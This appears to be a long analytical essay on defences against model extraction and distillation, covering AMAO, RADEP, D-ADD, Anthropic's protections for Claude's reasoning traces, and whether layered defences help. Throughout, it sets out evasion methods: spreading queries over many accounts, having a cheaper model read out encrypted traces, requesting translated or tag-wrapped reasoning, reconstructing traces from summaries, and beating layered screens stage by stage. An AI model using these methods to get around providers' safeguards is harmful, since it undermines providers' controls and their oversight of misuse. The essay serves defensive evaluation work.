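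The share of false answers could be much higher in practice than the planned 1 in 16. All the altered images come from the same 100 digits, and AMAO gives a flagged client the stored false answer whenever a new image resembles a stored one. Once it has stored a false answer for most of the 100 digits, most later queries would get false answers. Jiang and colleagues report only the planned rate, not how many false answers the copier received. A higher rate might help explain why AMAO worked better against JBDA-TR and CloudLeak, which alter real images, than against KnockoffNet, which sends unrelated ones.

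### AMAO's results

Jiang and colleagues ran all three attacks against four classifiers, trained on digits, clothing, small photographs and ImageNette. They let the copier use the target's architecture, which makes copying easier. They compared AMAO with DAWN when the API returned only labels, and with the better of reverse sigmoid and Adaptive Misinformation when it returned probabilities. They report that AMAO reduced the copies' accuracy much more than these defences did, and that falsifying one answer in 8 or one in 32 led to the same conclusions. DAWN is easy to beat, though, because its false answers serve mainly to mark ownership.

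AMAO lowered the accuracy of the service by less than 3%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this loss to adversarial training, since only flagged clients get false answers. The figure therefore applies to honest clients whom the detector never flags. A wrongly flagged client loses about 6 more percentage points, because one answer in 16 is false. The average accuracy for all honest clients would hardly reflect this extra loss, falling by only 0.06 points if AMAO wrongly flagged 1% of them.

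The tests also included copiers who knew about the detector, the false answers or the ownership test, and copiers who used D-DAE to recover the original answers. AMAO held up better than the other defences in these tests, though D-DAE weakened it somewhat. But each copier knew about only one phase. A copier who knew about all of them could combine methods, for example by using many accounts, checking the answers with a few images of known digits and training the copy further to remove the mark.

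Jiang and colleagues concede that their system is limited against a copier who has the provider's complete training set without the labels. This limit affects every phase. Such a copier doesn't need to push images over the decision boundary, so hardening makes little difference. The classifier is usually very confident about its own training images, so the detector rarely flags them, and without flags the system gives no false answers that could serve as evidence. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding image matching and dataset inference for this case, but they didn't test a version that includes them.

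### What many small accounts do to it

AMAO evaluates each query separately, so Jiang and colleagues consider it robust against attackers who split their queries among several accounts. Their test supports this claim only for the detector. AMAO uses a client's score to determine whether to return false answers, and that score needs about 50 queries to be reliable.

If the provider waits for 50 queries before acting, a copier can stop at 49 and open a new account. Every answer is then true and the provider stores no evidence, so only the hardening still works. At 49 queries per account, the JBDA-TR attack on digits takes 205 accounts, and a KnockoffNet attack with 60,000 queries takes 1,225. The reseller network of 20,000 accounts that Anthropic found could send 980,000 queries at the same limit.

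The provider could judge clients sooner. With a threshold of 0.40 and a detector that flags 80% of attacking queries and 20% of honest ones, it would catch 99% of accounts that send only attacking queries after ten queries. But it would also accuse 3.3% of honest clients, compared with 0.03% after 50 queries. Pooling the flags of linked accounts would work better, but AMAO has no step for that.

### RADEP

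RADEP responds to each query separately, so it doesn't have to wait for a client's score. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it with the same datasets, attacks and query budgets as AMAO. The table shows the JBDA-TR results beside their results for adversarial training alone. "Best earlier defence" means DAWN for hard labels, and the better of the reverse sigmoid and Adaptive Misinformation for soft labels.

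| Copy's accuracy (%) | No defence | Adversarial training alone | Best earlier defence | Full RADEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, hard labels | 91.23 | 88.93 | 87.30 | 65.17 |
| Clothing, hard labels | 79.33 | 77.87 | 74.21 | 63.52 |
| CIFAR-10, hard labels | 42.80 | 42.05 | 35.35 | 30.89 |
| ImageNette, hard labels | 51.27 | 47.22 | 47.88 | 43.90 |
| Digits, soft labels | 95.58 | 91.89 | 91.80 | 78.94 |
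| Clothing, soft labels | 81.44 | 82.51 | 75.48 | 59.78 |
| CIFAR-10, soft labels | 43.97 | 43.14 | 40.97 | 34.53 |
| ImageNette, soft labels | 55.76 | 54.86 | 50.70 | 46.35 |

In the first row, adversarial training alone lowers the copy's accuracy by 2.3 points, while the full system lowers it by 26.1. Across all eight rows, adversarial training alone accounts for about a ninth of the drop. The rest must come from the altered answers or from a combination of the parts. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless cite the 65.17% figure as evidence that their adversarial training works.

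Across all three attacks, the full RADEP system lowered the copies' accuracy by 15 points on average, about twice as much as the best earlier defence in each test. It had the least effect on KnockoffNet copies of the CIFAR-10 classifier that were trained on probabilities, which were 73.02% accurate without a defence, 71.35% with the best earlier one and 68.59% with RADEP. When the API returned only labels, RADEP cut the accuracy of KnockoffNet's CIFAR-10 copies from 69.37% to 47.07%. If a provider ran RADEP but still returned probabilities, this attacker's copy would be more than 21 points more accurate than if the provider returned only labels.

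The 65.17% also overstates the protection, because a copier doesn't have to use every answer. In Juuti and colleagues' experiment, a digit copy agreed with an undefended target on 82.9% of images after the first 100 queries, all of them real digits. The two experiments used different networks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a copier facing RADEP might well do better by stopping after 100 real digits than by sending 10,000 queries, since the answers to those 100 get only mild noise if the detector doesn't flag them. A copier with a few labelled images can easily test whether stopping early gives a better copy.

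Chakraborty and colleagues do not report results for some of what they set out to show. They name AMAO as a rival but compare it with RADEP only on detection, not on the accuracy of the copies. They describe RADEP as resilient against adaptive attackers but test none. They also report neither the accuracy of the defended service nor the success rate of the ownership test. Since even the least suspicious queries get some noise in their answers, the unmeasured effect on honest clients is an important gap.

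RADEP also includes a feedback loop, in which the provider regularly attacks its own system, adds the successful attacks to the training data and adjusts the detector's thresholds. This is sensible, but the attacks in the loop are designed to make the classifier give wrong answers. A provider could get better at resisting them without making its model any harder to copy, so the loop should also include copying attacks.

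### A detector joined to random labels

D-ADD is simpler, with no hardening or ownership mark. It uses Mei and colleagues' detector to compare an account's recent queries with the training data, and it returns random labels to flagged clients.

It responds more harshly than AMAO. A flagged client of a ten-class service gets a wrong label nine times in ten, instead of once in 16. This is why the CIFAR-10 copy made from a mixture of strange and realistic images reached only 25.9%. The detector also needs fewer queries, often between 8 and 32. If it needs 8, a copier who wants 60,000 true answers has to open about 8,600 accounts, compared with 1,225 against AMAO.

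False alarms reduce accuracy more under the harsher response. In the comparison of detectors, the threshold let 95% of honest queries through. If the provider answered the other 5% at random, a service that was 95% accurate would become about 4 percentage points less accurate for honest clients. AMAO, which gives a false answer to one in 16 flagged queries, could wrongly flag ten times as many honest queries and still lose less accuracy.

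### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic's system mainly protects the reasoning traces that Claude writes before its answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers these traces more attractive to copiers than the final answers. To find out how much the traces matter, Anthropic distilled Claude Opus 4.8 into another model. That model scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with the complete traces and 71.8% with summaries of them.

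The first part of the system is a set of access rules for stored reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* describes how Panfilov and colleagues got around the encryption of stored reasoning in 2026. They sent a strong model's encrypted trace to a cheaper model from the same family, which could read the trace and wrote it out word for word.

Anthropic's rules block this kind of transfer. Older Claude models can no longer read the traces of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, accounts created after August 31, 2026 also can't edit the earlier part of a conversation that contains reasoning. This stops a copier from placing the same trace in one new context after another until the model reveals it. Older accounts are exempt from the editing rule,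 so resellers may now value them more.

The second part is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that it has blocked requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%, close to that of its screens against biological weapons.

The third part penalizes repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. Since September 24, it has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so a copier who keeps rewording a request also pays for the attempts these safeguards block.

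### What fell by 90 to 99%

Anthropic reports that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99% less data, but this figure covers only reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that this is Anthropic's own estimate for its own platform, without independent measurement.

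The estimate counts only the extraction that Anthropic detects. If copiers switch to a method that the classifier misses, the estimate falls even though they may be extracting as much as before. Anthropic also introduced the measures at different times, so comparing the estimates before and after can't show which measures caused the fall. Some of the fall may come from copiers who moved to another company's model.

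Copiers also want more than reasoning tokens, as MiniMax's interest in code showed. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that DeepSeek's models could learn from the grades. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's count includes these explanations.

The traces that copiers can still extract may be useful to them. Suppose they used to extract a billion reasoning tokens in some period, or 500,000 traces of 2,000 tokens each. A fall of 90 to 99% would leave between 5,000 and 50,000 traces. A test of Antidistillation Sampling on school maths used traces for only 5,231 questions to train its student models. A laboratory building a general model needs far more variety, but it could still make good use of 50,000 well-chosen traces.

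Copiers can also work from the summaries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that a weak model can expand a summary and the final answer into a plausible full trace. After reinforcement learning, students trained on these reconstructions improved about as much as students trained on the original traces. The 8.6-point gap that Anthropic measured between full and summarised traces might therefore shrink if the copier continues training with reinforcement learning.

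Even a rough estimate of a tenfold fall is good evidence that known extraction methods now work much less well. Anthropic says that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the whole set of defences, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last.

### What it costs developers and Anthropic

Some developers had to update their software because of the rules on stored reasoning. Others will have permitted requests blocked by the classifier and still pay for them. The charge itself is small. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of a developer's requests and all requests cost about the same, the blocked requests make up 0.1% of the bill.

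The interruption is likely to matter more. An agent may send hundreds of requests to finish one task. If each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 200 requests is

$$1-0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

The published rate is an upper limit and false alarms probably cluster, so most agents would trigger fewer than the rate implies. Developers whose honest work resembles extraction are most at risk. A tutoring service, for example, might regularly ask Claude to explain in another language how it reached an earlier answer.

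许 reports that Anthropic also lost revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, and calls the loss meaningful without giving a sum. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $5 million before the cost of running the models.

Copiers are paying customers and defences cost money, so a provider earns more in the short run by doing nothing. Anthropic wants other model developers and the platforms that serve models to build similar defences, because copiers can otherwise switch to a less protected model. It is uncertain how many will do so, since a provider with weak defences may gain those customers.

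### What an end-to-end test should contain

A test of a complete system should show how good a copy an attacker can make for a given cost, and what honest clients lose. None of the tests above shows both.

A test has to state the attacker's resources explicitly. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* proposes stating how many queries the attacker can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the API allows. The numbers of queries and prompts can differ because an attacker can send the same prompt several times and keep the best answer. What the API allows includes details such as whether clients can write the beginning of the model's reply, which earlier Claude models allowed and Anthropic removed with Opus 4.6. Work on the attacker's own computers doesn't count toward these limits. For a complete system, the test should also state the number of accounts the attacker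 has and the cost of replacing them.

Within those limits, the attacker should be free to choose the best strategy against the whole system, including stopping early, discarding doubtful answers and training the copy further. In one experiment in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Antidistillation Sampling clearly weakened a small student model at settings that reduced the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%. After reinforcement learning, the student at each setting was almost as good as one trained on unaltered traces, so testing only up to distillation would have made the defence look successful.

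Researchers should also test the system with one layer removed at a time. A four-layer system would need six versions: the full system, one with no defence, and four that each lack one layer. RADEP's experiments covered 24 combinations of attack, dataset and answer type, so six versions would need 144 copies, or 432 with three runs of each. That is practical for small classifiers. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Chakraborty and colleagues did this, so their results don't show which layers are worth using.

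The system should be tested separately on honest clients, with error rates reported for each client as well as for each query. The clients' images should come from different sources than the training data, and some should come from bad cameras or unusual businesses. The test should count how many honest clients the system flags and how many wrong answers those clients receive, because the service's average accuracy does not show either number.

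AMAO and RADEP protected only classifiers with ten classes, and the largest classifier was ResNet34, a 34-layer network that is small by current standards. With hundreds of classes, the probabilities a model returns help a copier more, and images from honest customers are harder to classify confidently. A language model differs even more from these classifiers, because its customers may ask exactly what a copier would.

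To test each layer of protection on a service such as Claude, Anthropic could give an outside team a fixed sum of money and a stock of accounts in a closed test environment. The team would collect what it could with each layer switched off in turn, then train the same open model on each collection and compare the copies. Anthropic can't run this test on the live service by switching a layer off for a random half of accounts, because copiers with thousands of accounts would soon move their traffic to the unprotected half.

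## Whether several layers protect better than one

Researchers haven't tested AMAO or RADEP with single layers removed, so the case for combining defences still rests largely on argument. It has five premises:

1. No single layer is enough.
2. The layers fail against different attackers.
3. They don't undo one another.
4. Their combined burden on honest clients is acceptable.
5. Raising the attacker's cost is worthwhile even if copying remains possible.

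There is good evidence that no single layer is enough. A copier with plenty of images like the provider's gets past most query detectors. One who trains only on labels gets around most changes to the probabilities, and one who keeps the copy private never faces an ownership test. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) write that defences against extraction can detect it or slow it down but can't prevent it. Zhao and colleagues write that each type of defence has its own strengths and limits, which makes it hard for a provider to choose. A second layer helps if it covers some of the gaps left by the first, but this evidence doesn't show whether it does.

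### When layers miss the same attacks

Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 20% of attacks, and it blocks an attack if any layer catches it. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is $0.2^3 = 0.008$, or 0.8%. If all three miss the same attacks, the share is 20%, and the second and third layers add nothing. The share could also be zero, if each layer missed a different fifth of the attacks.

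In general, the share that gets through is

$$m_1 \times m_{2|1} \times m_{3|1,2}$$

where $m_1$ is the first layer's miss rate, $m_{2|1}$ is the second layer's miss rate on attacks that have already passed the first, and $m_{3|1,2}$ is the third's on attacks that have passed both. A provider that tests each layer separately learns none of these except $m_1$.

Differences in attackers' skill alone can make layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose an API has three layers of protection, and half the attacks come from amateurs and half from experts. Each layer misses 2% of the amateurs' attacks and 38% of the experts', for an average miss rate of 20%. If the layers fail independently within each group, 5.5% of the experts' attacks and 2.7% of all attacks get past all three. That is more than three times the 0.8% that would get through if each layer independently missed 20% of all attacks.

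Layers that act at different stages can also share an assumption. EDM acts during training, Mei and colleagues' detector acts on queries, and Adaptive Misinformation acts on answers, but all three depend on the copier sending images unlike the provider's. A copier with images similar to the provider's gets around them all. In AMAO, the false answers and the stored evidence both depend on the detector, so a copier the detector never flags avoids three of the four layers.

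The multiplication works for screens that block requests, which is how providers mostly stop misuse. It fits less well for hardening, which makes a copy somewhat worse rather than catching or missing the copier, and for ownership marks, which do nothing until a copy exists.

### Ensembles of weak defences

The best-known test of whether weak defences protect better when combined comes from research on adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three combined defences. Their attacker knew everything about the classifier and its defences, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would fool the whole system. They measured the change as a straight-line distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

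One combination joined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. The first learned to tell normal images from altered ones. The second did the same using the classifier's inner layers. The third checked whether an image's features in the last hidden layer fell where those of normal images usually fall. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it.

On CIFAR-10, fooling the unprotected classifier took an average change of 0.11, while fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, about 60% more. The larger change would still be too small to notice. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a change of 0.18 spread evenly over them would move each by less than one of the usual 256 brightness levels.

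He and colleagues also built altered images to fool one detector at a time and checked how often these fooled the others.

| Images built to fool | Also fooled the image detector | Also fooled the inner-layer detector | Also fooled the feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feature detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The feature detector added almost no protection, catching only 4 to 8% of the images that had fooled one of the others. The image and inner-layer detectors partly compensated for each other, since an attacker who knew about only one of them would have failed about half the time against the other. An attacker who knew about all three and optimised against them together defeated the combination.

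The parts of the other two combinations were designed to work together, but Warren He and colleagues fooled both systems on every image they tried. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's answers to an image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and rejects the image if the answers differ too much. On handwritten digits, the change needed to fool the classifier was 1.38 with no defence, 3.86 with colour reduction alone and 4.76 with the full system. Smoothing alone had almost no effect. The other system combines the votes of a general classifier and specialist classifiers for subsets of the digits, which raised the change needed to 2.50.

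These results don't carry over directly to someone trying to copy a model. The attacker in He and colleagues' study could run the defences privately and adjust an image thousands of times before submitting it. Someone copying a model has to learn about the provider's layers of defence by sending queries, which cost money and leave a record.

*ATHENA* (2020) offers more support for combining weak defences. Each defence is a classifier trained on images altered by a particular transformation, and the system combines the classifiers' answers, for instance by majority vote. Two or three transformations rarely worked against every type of attack, but the defences in a larger and more varied set could make up for one another's weaknesses. So variety may matter more than the number of layers. Cunningham and colleagues get some variety from only two parts, a probe and a classifier that make partly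 different mistakes.

Layered screens against misuse are also weaker when an attacker can defeat each layer separately. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that stopped standard attacks on a set of clearly harmful requests, but an attacker who dealt with its stages one at a time usually got through. The difficulty of the layers then adds up instead of multiplying, as with a bicycle lock. Three dials with ten digits each have 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 30 tries. A provider can make such attacks harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request, though this gives honest users less help understanding what went wrong.

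### Protections that clash

A provider often needs to protect its model against several threats, and the methods can interfere with one another. Szyller and Asokan tested six pairs of methods, each combining one way of proving ownership with one change to training. They trained over 1,000 models to classify digits, clothing and small photographs.

The ownership methods were a trigger-set watermark, dataset inference and "radioactive data". Radioactive data is a set of training images with changes too small to see. A model trained on them does slightly better on the changed images than on the originals, which shows that its maker used the data.

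The changes to training were adversarial training and differentially private training. The private method caps each example's influence on an update and adds random noise, so that the model reveals little about any one person in its data.

| Clothing classifier | Ownership method alone | With private training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark: trigger images given the planted label | 99% | **30%** | 99% |
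| Radioactive data: advantage on changed images (difference in loss) | 0.191 | 0.11 | **0.000** |
| Dataset inference: probability of so strong a match by chance | Under $10^{-30}$ | Under $10^{-30}$ | Under $10^{-30}$ |

Three of the six pairs of defences conflicted. Private training ruined the watermark because the watermark depends on the model memorising a few strange images, which private training is designed to prevent. Radioactive data survived private training better because many of its images push the model in the same direction, so no single image needs much influence. Adversarial training erased the mark left by radioactive data because the hidden changes in those images resemble the small alterations that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore.

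The remaining conflict, which the table doesn't show, is between watermarking and adversarial training. The watermark survived adversarial training, but the model's accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 69% to 51%. Szyller and Asokan had expected adversarial training to damage the watermark instead. They suspect that the watermark's randomly labelled trigger images are closer to ordinary images than they look, which gives an attacker a wrong label to aim for.

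Weakening either method didn't solve the problem. Training the watermark separately, without the privacy limits, restored it fully on digits and clothing, but only to 67% on the small photographs. It is debatable whether a model trained this way still counts as private. The same approach hardly helped the two pairs that involved adversarial training.

Dataset inference worked alongside every defense it was combined with, but it has a serious flaw. Szyller and Asokan found that it could wrongly identify a model as stolen when the model had been trained independently on similar data, even if the two training sets had no images in common.

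### Predicting which defences will clash

Defences can clash even when they act at different stages, contrary to a common rule of thumb. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tested 30 further pairs on images of clothing and faces. Of the 24 pairs that acted at different stages, 8 clashed, while all 6 pairs that acted at the same stage worked. The study left out pairs in which both defences change the training process, because those can't be combined without redesigning them. The result matters for AMAO because its defences are also spread over different stages.

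According to Duddu and colleagues, a later defence can conflict with an earlier one by overwriting its effect or by removing a weakness it relies on. Trigger-set watermarks rely on the weakness that lets a few odd training examples plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Defences against malicious training data remove this kind of behaviour. When Duddu and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked clothing classifier on clean images, the share of trigger images that got the planted label fell from 99.9% to 10.2%, about what guessing would give.

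A provider can check for these causes with a short series of questions:

- If both defences act at the same stage, does the later one change the whole model or every training example? If so, expect a clash.
- If they act at different stages, does the earlier one rely on a weakness, and does the later one remove that weakness? If both are true, expect a clash.

Predictions based on these questions were correct for 27 of the 30 pairs, and for a 28th after Duddu and colleagues adjusted the settings. Predictions based on the rule of thumb were correct for 16. The two remaining errors were both pairs wrongly predicted to be compatible. In one, fairness training moved the decision boundary and dataset inference stopped working. In the other, pruning a hardened model removed much of its resistance to adversarial examples.

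Duddu and colleagues found that adversarial training worked well with DAWN, which plants its mark through false answers. Copies of the adversarially trained clothing classifier still repeated all of DAWN's false answers, and the classifier resisted adversarial examples as well as before. The result bears directly on systems like AMAO, but Duddu and colleagues didn't measure whether adversarial training still made the copies less accurate, which is why AMAO uses it.

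Neither study included query detectors, which can conflict with other layers. If a provider bans a copier early, it also stops planting evidence. Suppose DAWN falsifies 0.5% of answers and needs 109 false answers to identify a client of a ten-class service. The client then has to send about 21,800 queries before it can be identified, and a ban after 1,000 queries leaves only about five false answers. Banning is probably still better, since it prevents most of the copying, but the provider can't count on the full benefit of both layers.

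### Defences that help a different attacker

Two defences can each work as intended and still leave the provider worse off. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveyed how defences against one risk affect others. Adversarial training makes it easier to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It may also make copying the model easier, though the evidence on this conflicts.

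Explanations have a clearer effect. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had earned $2,000 more. This is useful and fair to the applicant, but it also reveals a point on the model's decision boundary. The survey cites work in which copiers used such explanations to make accurate, faithful copies with fewer queries than with predictions alone.

The later study's test for conflicts doesn't detect this. Duddu and colleagues combined adversarial training, explanations and DAWN, and the combination counts as compatible because all three kept working. The test checks whether each defence still does what its designers intended, and explanations aren't meant to prevent copying. A provider worried about copying would also need to check whether the full combination helps attackers make better copies.

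Some side effects are helpful. According to the survey, adversarial training can make false ownership claims harder, because fewer of the accuser's altered images will fool an innocent company's model. Wang and Luan cite a case in which a hidden behaviour planted in a model made later copying less effective. The survey attributes most of these interactions to defences changing how much a model overfits or memorises its training data, which many attacks depend on. *Amulet* (2025), which presents software for testing interactions, notes that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind them.

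### What honest clients bear

Independent failures help the provider catch attackers, but they increase the number of false alarms. If three layers each wrongly flag 1% of honest queries and any one of them can block a query, the share blocked is

$$1 - 0.99^3 = 2.97\%$$

A customer who sends 100 queries would then have a 95% chance of at least one wrongful block.

The provider can change the blocking rule. This table assumes that each layer misses 20% of attacks and flags 1% of honest queries, and that all errors are independent. The second check in the last row catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of the honest queries that reach it.

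| Rule | Attacks missed | Honest queries blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 20% | 1% |
| Block if any of three layers objects | 0.8% | 2.97% |
| Block if at least two object | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| Block if all three object | 48.8% | 0.0001% |
| If any objects, let a second check decide | 5.8% | 0.15% |

Blocking a query only when at least two layers flag it misses fewer attacks and blocks fewer honest queries than using one layer alone. It also blocks far fewer honest queries than letting any one layer decide. Under this rule, a customer who sends 100 honest queries has about a 14% chance of having at least one blocked.

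Anthropic uses this arrangement to screen for dangerous requests and compares it to passing a difficult case to a manager. The system refuses fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that reach the second stage.

The 5% error rate in the example may be too low. The honest queries that reach the second check are unusual, and whatever made the first layer flag them may make the second check block them. If the second check wrongly blocked 30% of them, the overall error rate would be 0.9%, nearly as high as with one layer alone. The provider therefore has to measure the second check on honest queries that the first layer flagged, since its error rate on ordinary traffic will be much lower.

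Shared errors also affect which customers are wrongly flagged. If all three layers wrongly flag the same 1% of queries, the total stays at 1%, but that low figure can hide the fact that nearly all of those queries come from a few customers, such as a clinic with an old camera. Because every layer flags the clinic, the flags seem to confirm one another.

Second checks on whole accounts take more work because a person often has to do them. With 100,000 honest clients and a 2.97% false-positive rate, a provider would have to review about 3,000 accounts. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take roughly 740 hours.

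Combined defences also burden honest clients in other ways. Duddu and colleagues note that the computation and delays add up. Accuracy losses apparently don't have to, since in the combinations that worked, the model was about as accurate as with the more damaging defence alone, though they don't know why. Whether the total burden is acceptable depends mostly on what happens to a flagged client. A short delay on 3% of queries might be tolerable, but false answers to 3% of a clinic's queries would not be.

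### What a higher cost achieves

Copying makes financial sense while it costs less than getting equally good training data some other way. Either way, the copier has to train a model, so that cost roughly cancels out. If $n$ answers at price $c$ are enough without a defence, and the defence multiplies the number of queries by $r$, copying remains the cheaper option as long as

$$r\,n\,c < A$$

where $A$ is the cost of the alternative data.

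KnockoffNet's 60,000 answers cost $120 at $2 per thousand. If people would label the same images for 5 cents each (an invented price), the labels would cost $3,000, so a defence would have to make copying 25 times as expensive before the copier could save money by switching. Hiding among harmless queries raises the cost eightfold, but only to $960. But someone copying a classifier of ImageNet photographs can get nearly the same accuracy from free labels, so even a small increase in cost would remove the reason to copy.

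For language models the gap may be much wider. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would cost $160,000, assuming 2,000 tokens each at $5 per million tokens. Frequent account closures might add $2.4 million, as in the earlier example. Paying people to write 16 million worked answers at $10 each would cost $160 million. In practice, a company would use fewer examples or let its own model practise on problems with checkable answers, so the real alternative is cheaper but hard to price. Still, account costs alone seem unlikely to stop a large company.

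Making a model more expensive to copy can stop people with little money and slow down everyone else. The delay helps because a copy of last year's model is worth less than a copy of the current one. MiniMax's quick switch to a newly released Claude model suggests that copiers also value newer models more.

Some defences make a model more expensive to copy, while others limit how good the copy can get. A well-funded copier can overcome the first kind by paying for more queries, even eight times as many. The second kind is a more serious obstacle, as long as it holds up against someone who knows about it, because the copy stays poor however many answers the copier collects, and the copier has to find a new method.

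### Making each answer cost some work

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes a way to make extraction take more computation without changing any answers. The client's computer has to solve a puzzle before it can read the model's prediction. The puzzle gets harder as the provider estimates that the account has extracted more information, so an ordinary customer should barely notice it.

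The method's estimate uses a measure from PATE, a technique for private training. PATE trains several models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on each answer, with some noise added. The answer reveals little about any one part of the data when nearly all the models agree, and more when they are divided. An account that keeps sending queries on which the models disagree therefore builds up a high score and gets harder puzzles.

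A typical proof-of-work puzzle asks for a number that, combined with a given text, produces a hash starting with $k$ zero bits. The only known way to find one is to keep guessing, which takes about $2^k$ attempts, while checking a solution takes one hash computation. Each extra zero bit doubles the work. A computer that makes a million guesses a second needs about one second for 20 bits and 18 minutes for 30.

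At one second per answer, KnockoffNet's 60,000 queries would take an extra 17 hours on one machine, which is no obstacle. At 18 minutes each, they would take about 18,000 hours, but the copier can spread the work over many machines. At 5 cents per machine-hour (again an invented price), the total is around $900. Specialised hardware makes guesses much faster than an ordinary computer, so the puzzles could burden a small customer more than a large laboratory.

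Each account is scored separately, so someone who spreads the copying over thousands of accounts might never be given a hard puzzle. The method also relies on recognising unusual queries, and someone copying a language model doesn't need to send any.

The main advantage of slowing responses to suspected users is that it does less harm to those wrongly suspected. A clinic wrongly flagged because of its old camera would wait longer for its results, but they would still be correct. A provider can therefore slow responses on weaker evidence than it would need to give false answers or close an account.

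### Going to another model

If two providers sell models of similar quality and one doubles the cost of copying its model, a sensible copier will copy the other. The first provider has still protected its own investment, but total copying may hardly change. The same applies to misuse, since an attacker has no reason to attack a well-guarded model when one that is easier to break would also help them.

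Models with public weights further limit the value of protection. Anyone can download such a model, run it without monitoring and, if the licence allows, train on its answers. A copier will therefore pay to copy a protected model only if it can do something the best open model can't, or do it better. Protection is worth most to a provider whose model is clearly ahead of open models, and its value falls as they catch up.

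A successful copy can also spread. Defences that raise the cost of copying a model to $3 million might deter 99 companies out of 100, but if the last one pays and publishes the copy's weights, the others can use it for free. Raising the cost works best against copiers who keep their copies private, because then each one has to pay the full amount.

These points weaken the economic case for defence but don't eliminate it. Copies are usually worse than the original, and switching providers may mean using a weaker model. In cases of misuse, a provider that stops helping with dangerous projects removes one source of help, even if others remain. This does the most good when no other model is capable enough to help much.

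### The case for one strong layer

Someone sceptical of layering could accept most of this and still prefer to spend the whole budget on one good defence. Feature squeezing forced attackers to make larger changes to images of digits, and colour reduction alone accounted for nearly three quarters of that increase. More recently, Anthropic replaced separate screens for prompts and answers with a single classifier for both, and successful jailbreak attempts fell by more than half. Adding a third screen that checked only prompts or only answers might not have helped.

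A single layer is much easier to test than several. Duddu and colleagues started from 11 defences, which form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three. Szyller and Asokan warn that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. A provider that adds a layer without testing the combination may weaken a defence it already relies on.

The best argument for several layers is that if a provider has only one and it fails, no other defence remains. A provider can't know in advance which defence someone will break, and fixing a broken one takes time. For some models there is also a theoretical limit on what any detector can learn from queries, so a stronger detector isn't always an option. Anthropic later added the probe to its single classifier because the combination cost less and was harder to fool.

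Layers do different jobs, which justifies one good layer for each job but not several for the same job. An ownership mark can help identify a copy after its release, which no query detector can do, but it cannot take back a dangerous answer. A provider that mainly fears misuse therefore has little use for one.

RADEP's results provide some evidence that a simple measure and a complicated one can strengthen each other. Against KnockoffNet on CIFAR-10, returning only labels lowered the copy's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and RADEP with probabilities lowered it by 4.4. Together they lowered it by 26 points, far more than the sum of the two, although the comparison is imperfect because RADEP behaves differently when the API returns only labels. Returning only labels costs nothing to run and was almost as effective alone as RADEP with probabilities. This suggests that a provider whose customers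 don't need the probabilities should try it first, then measure what each further layer adds.
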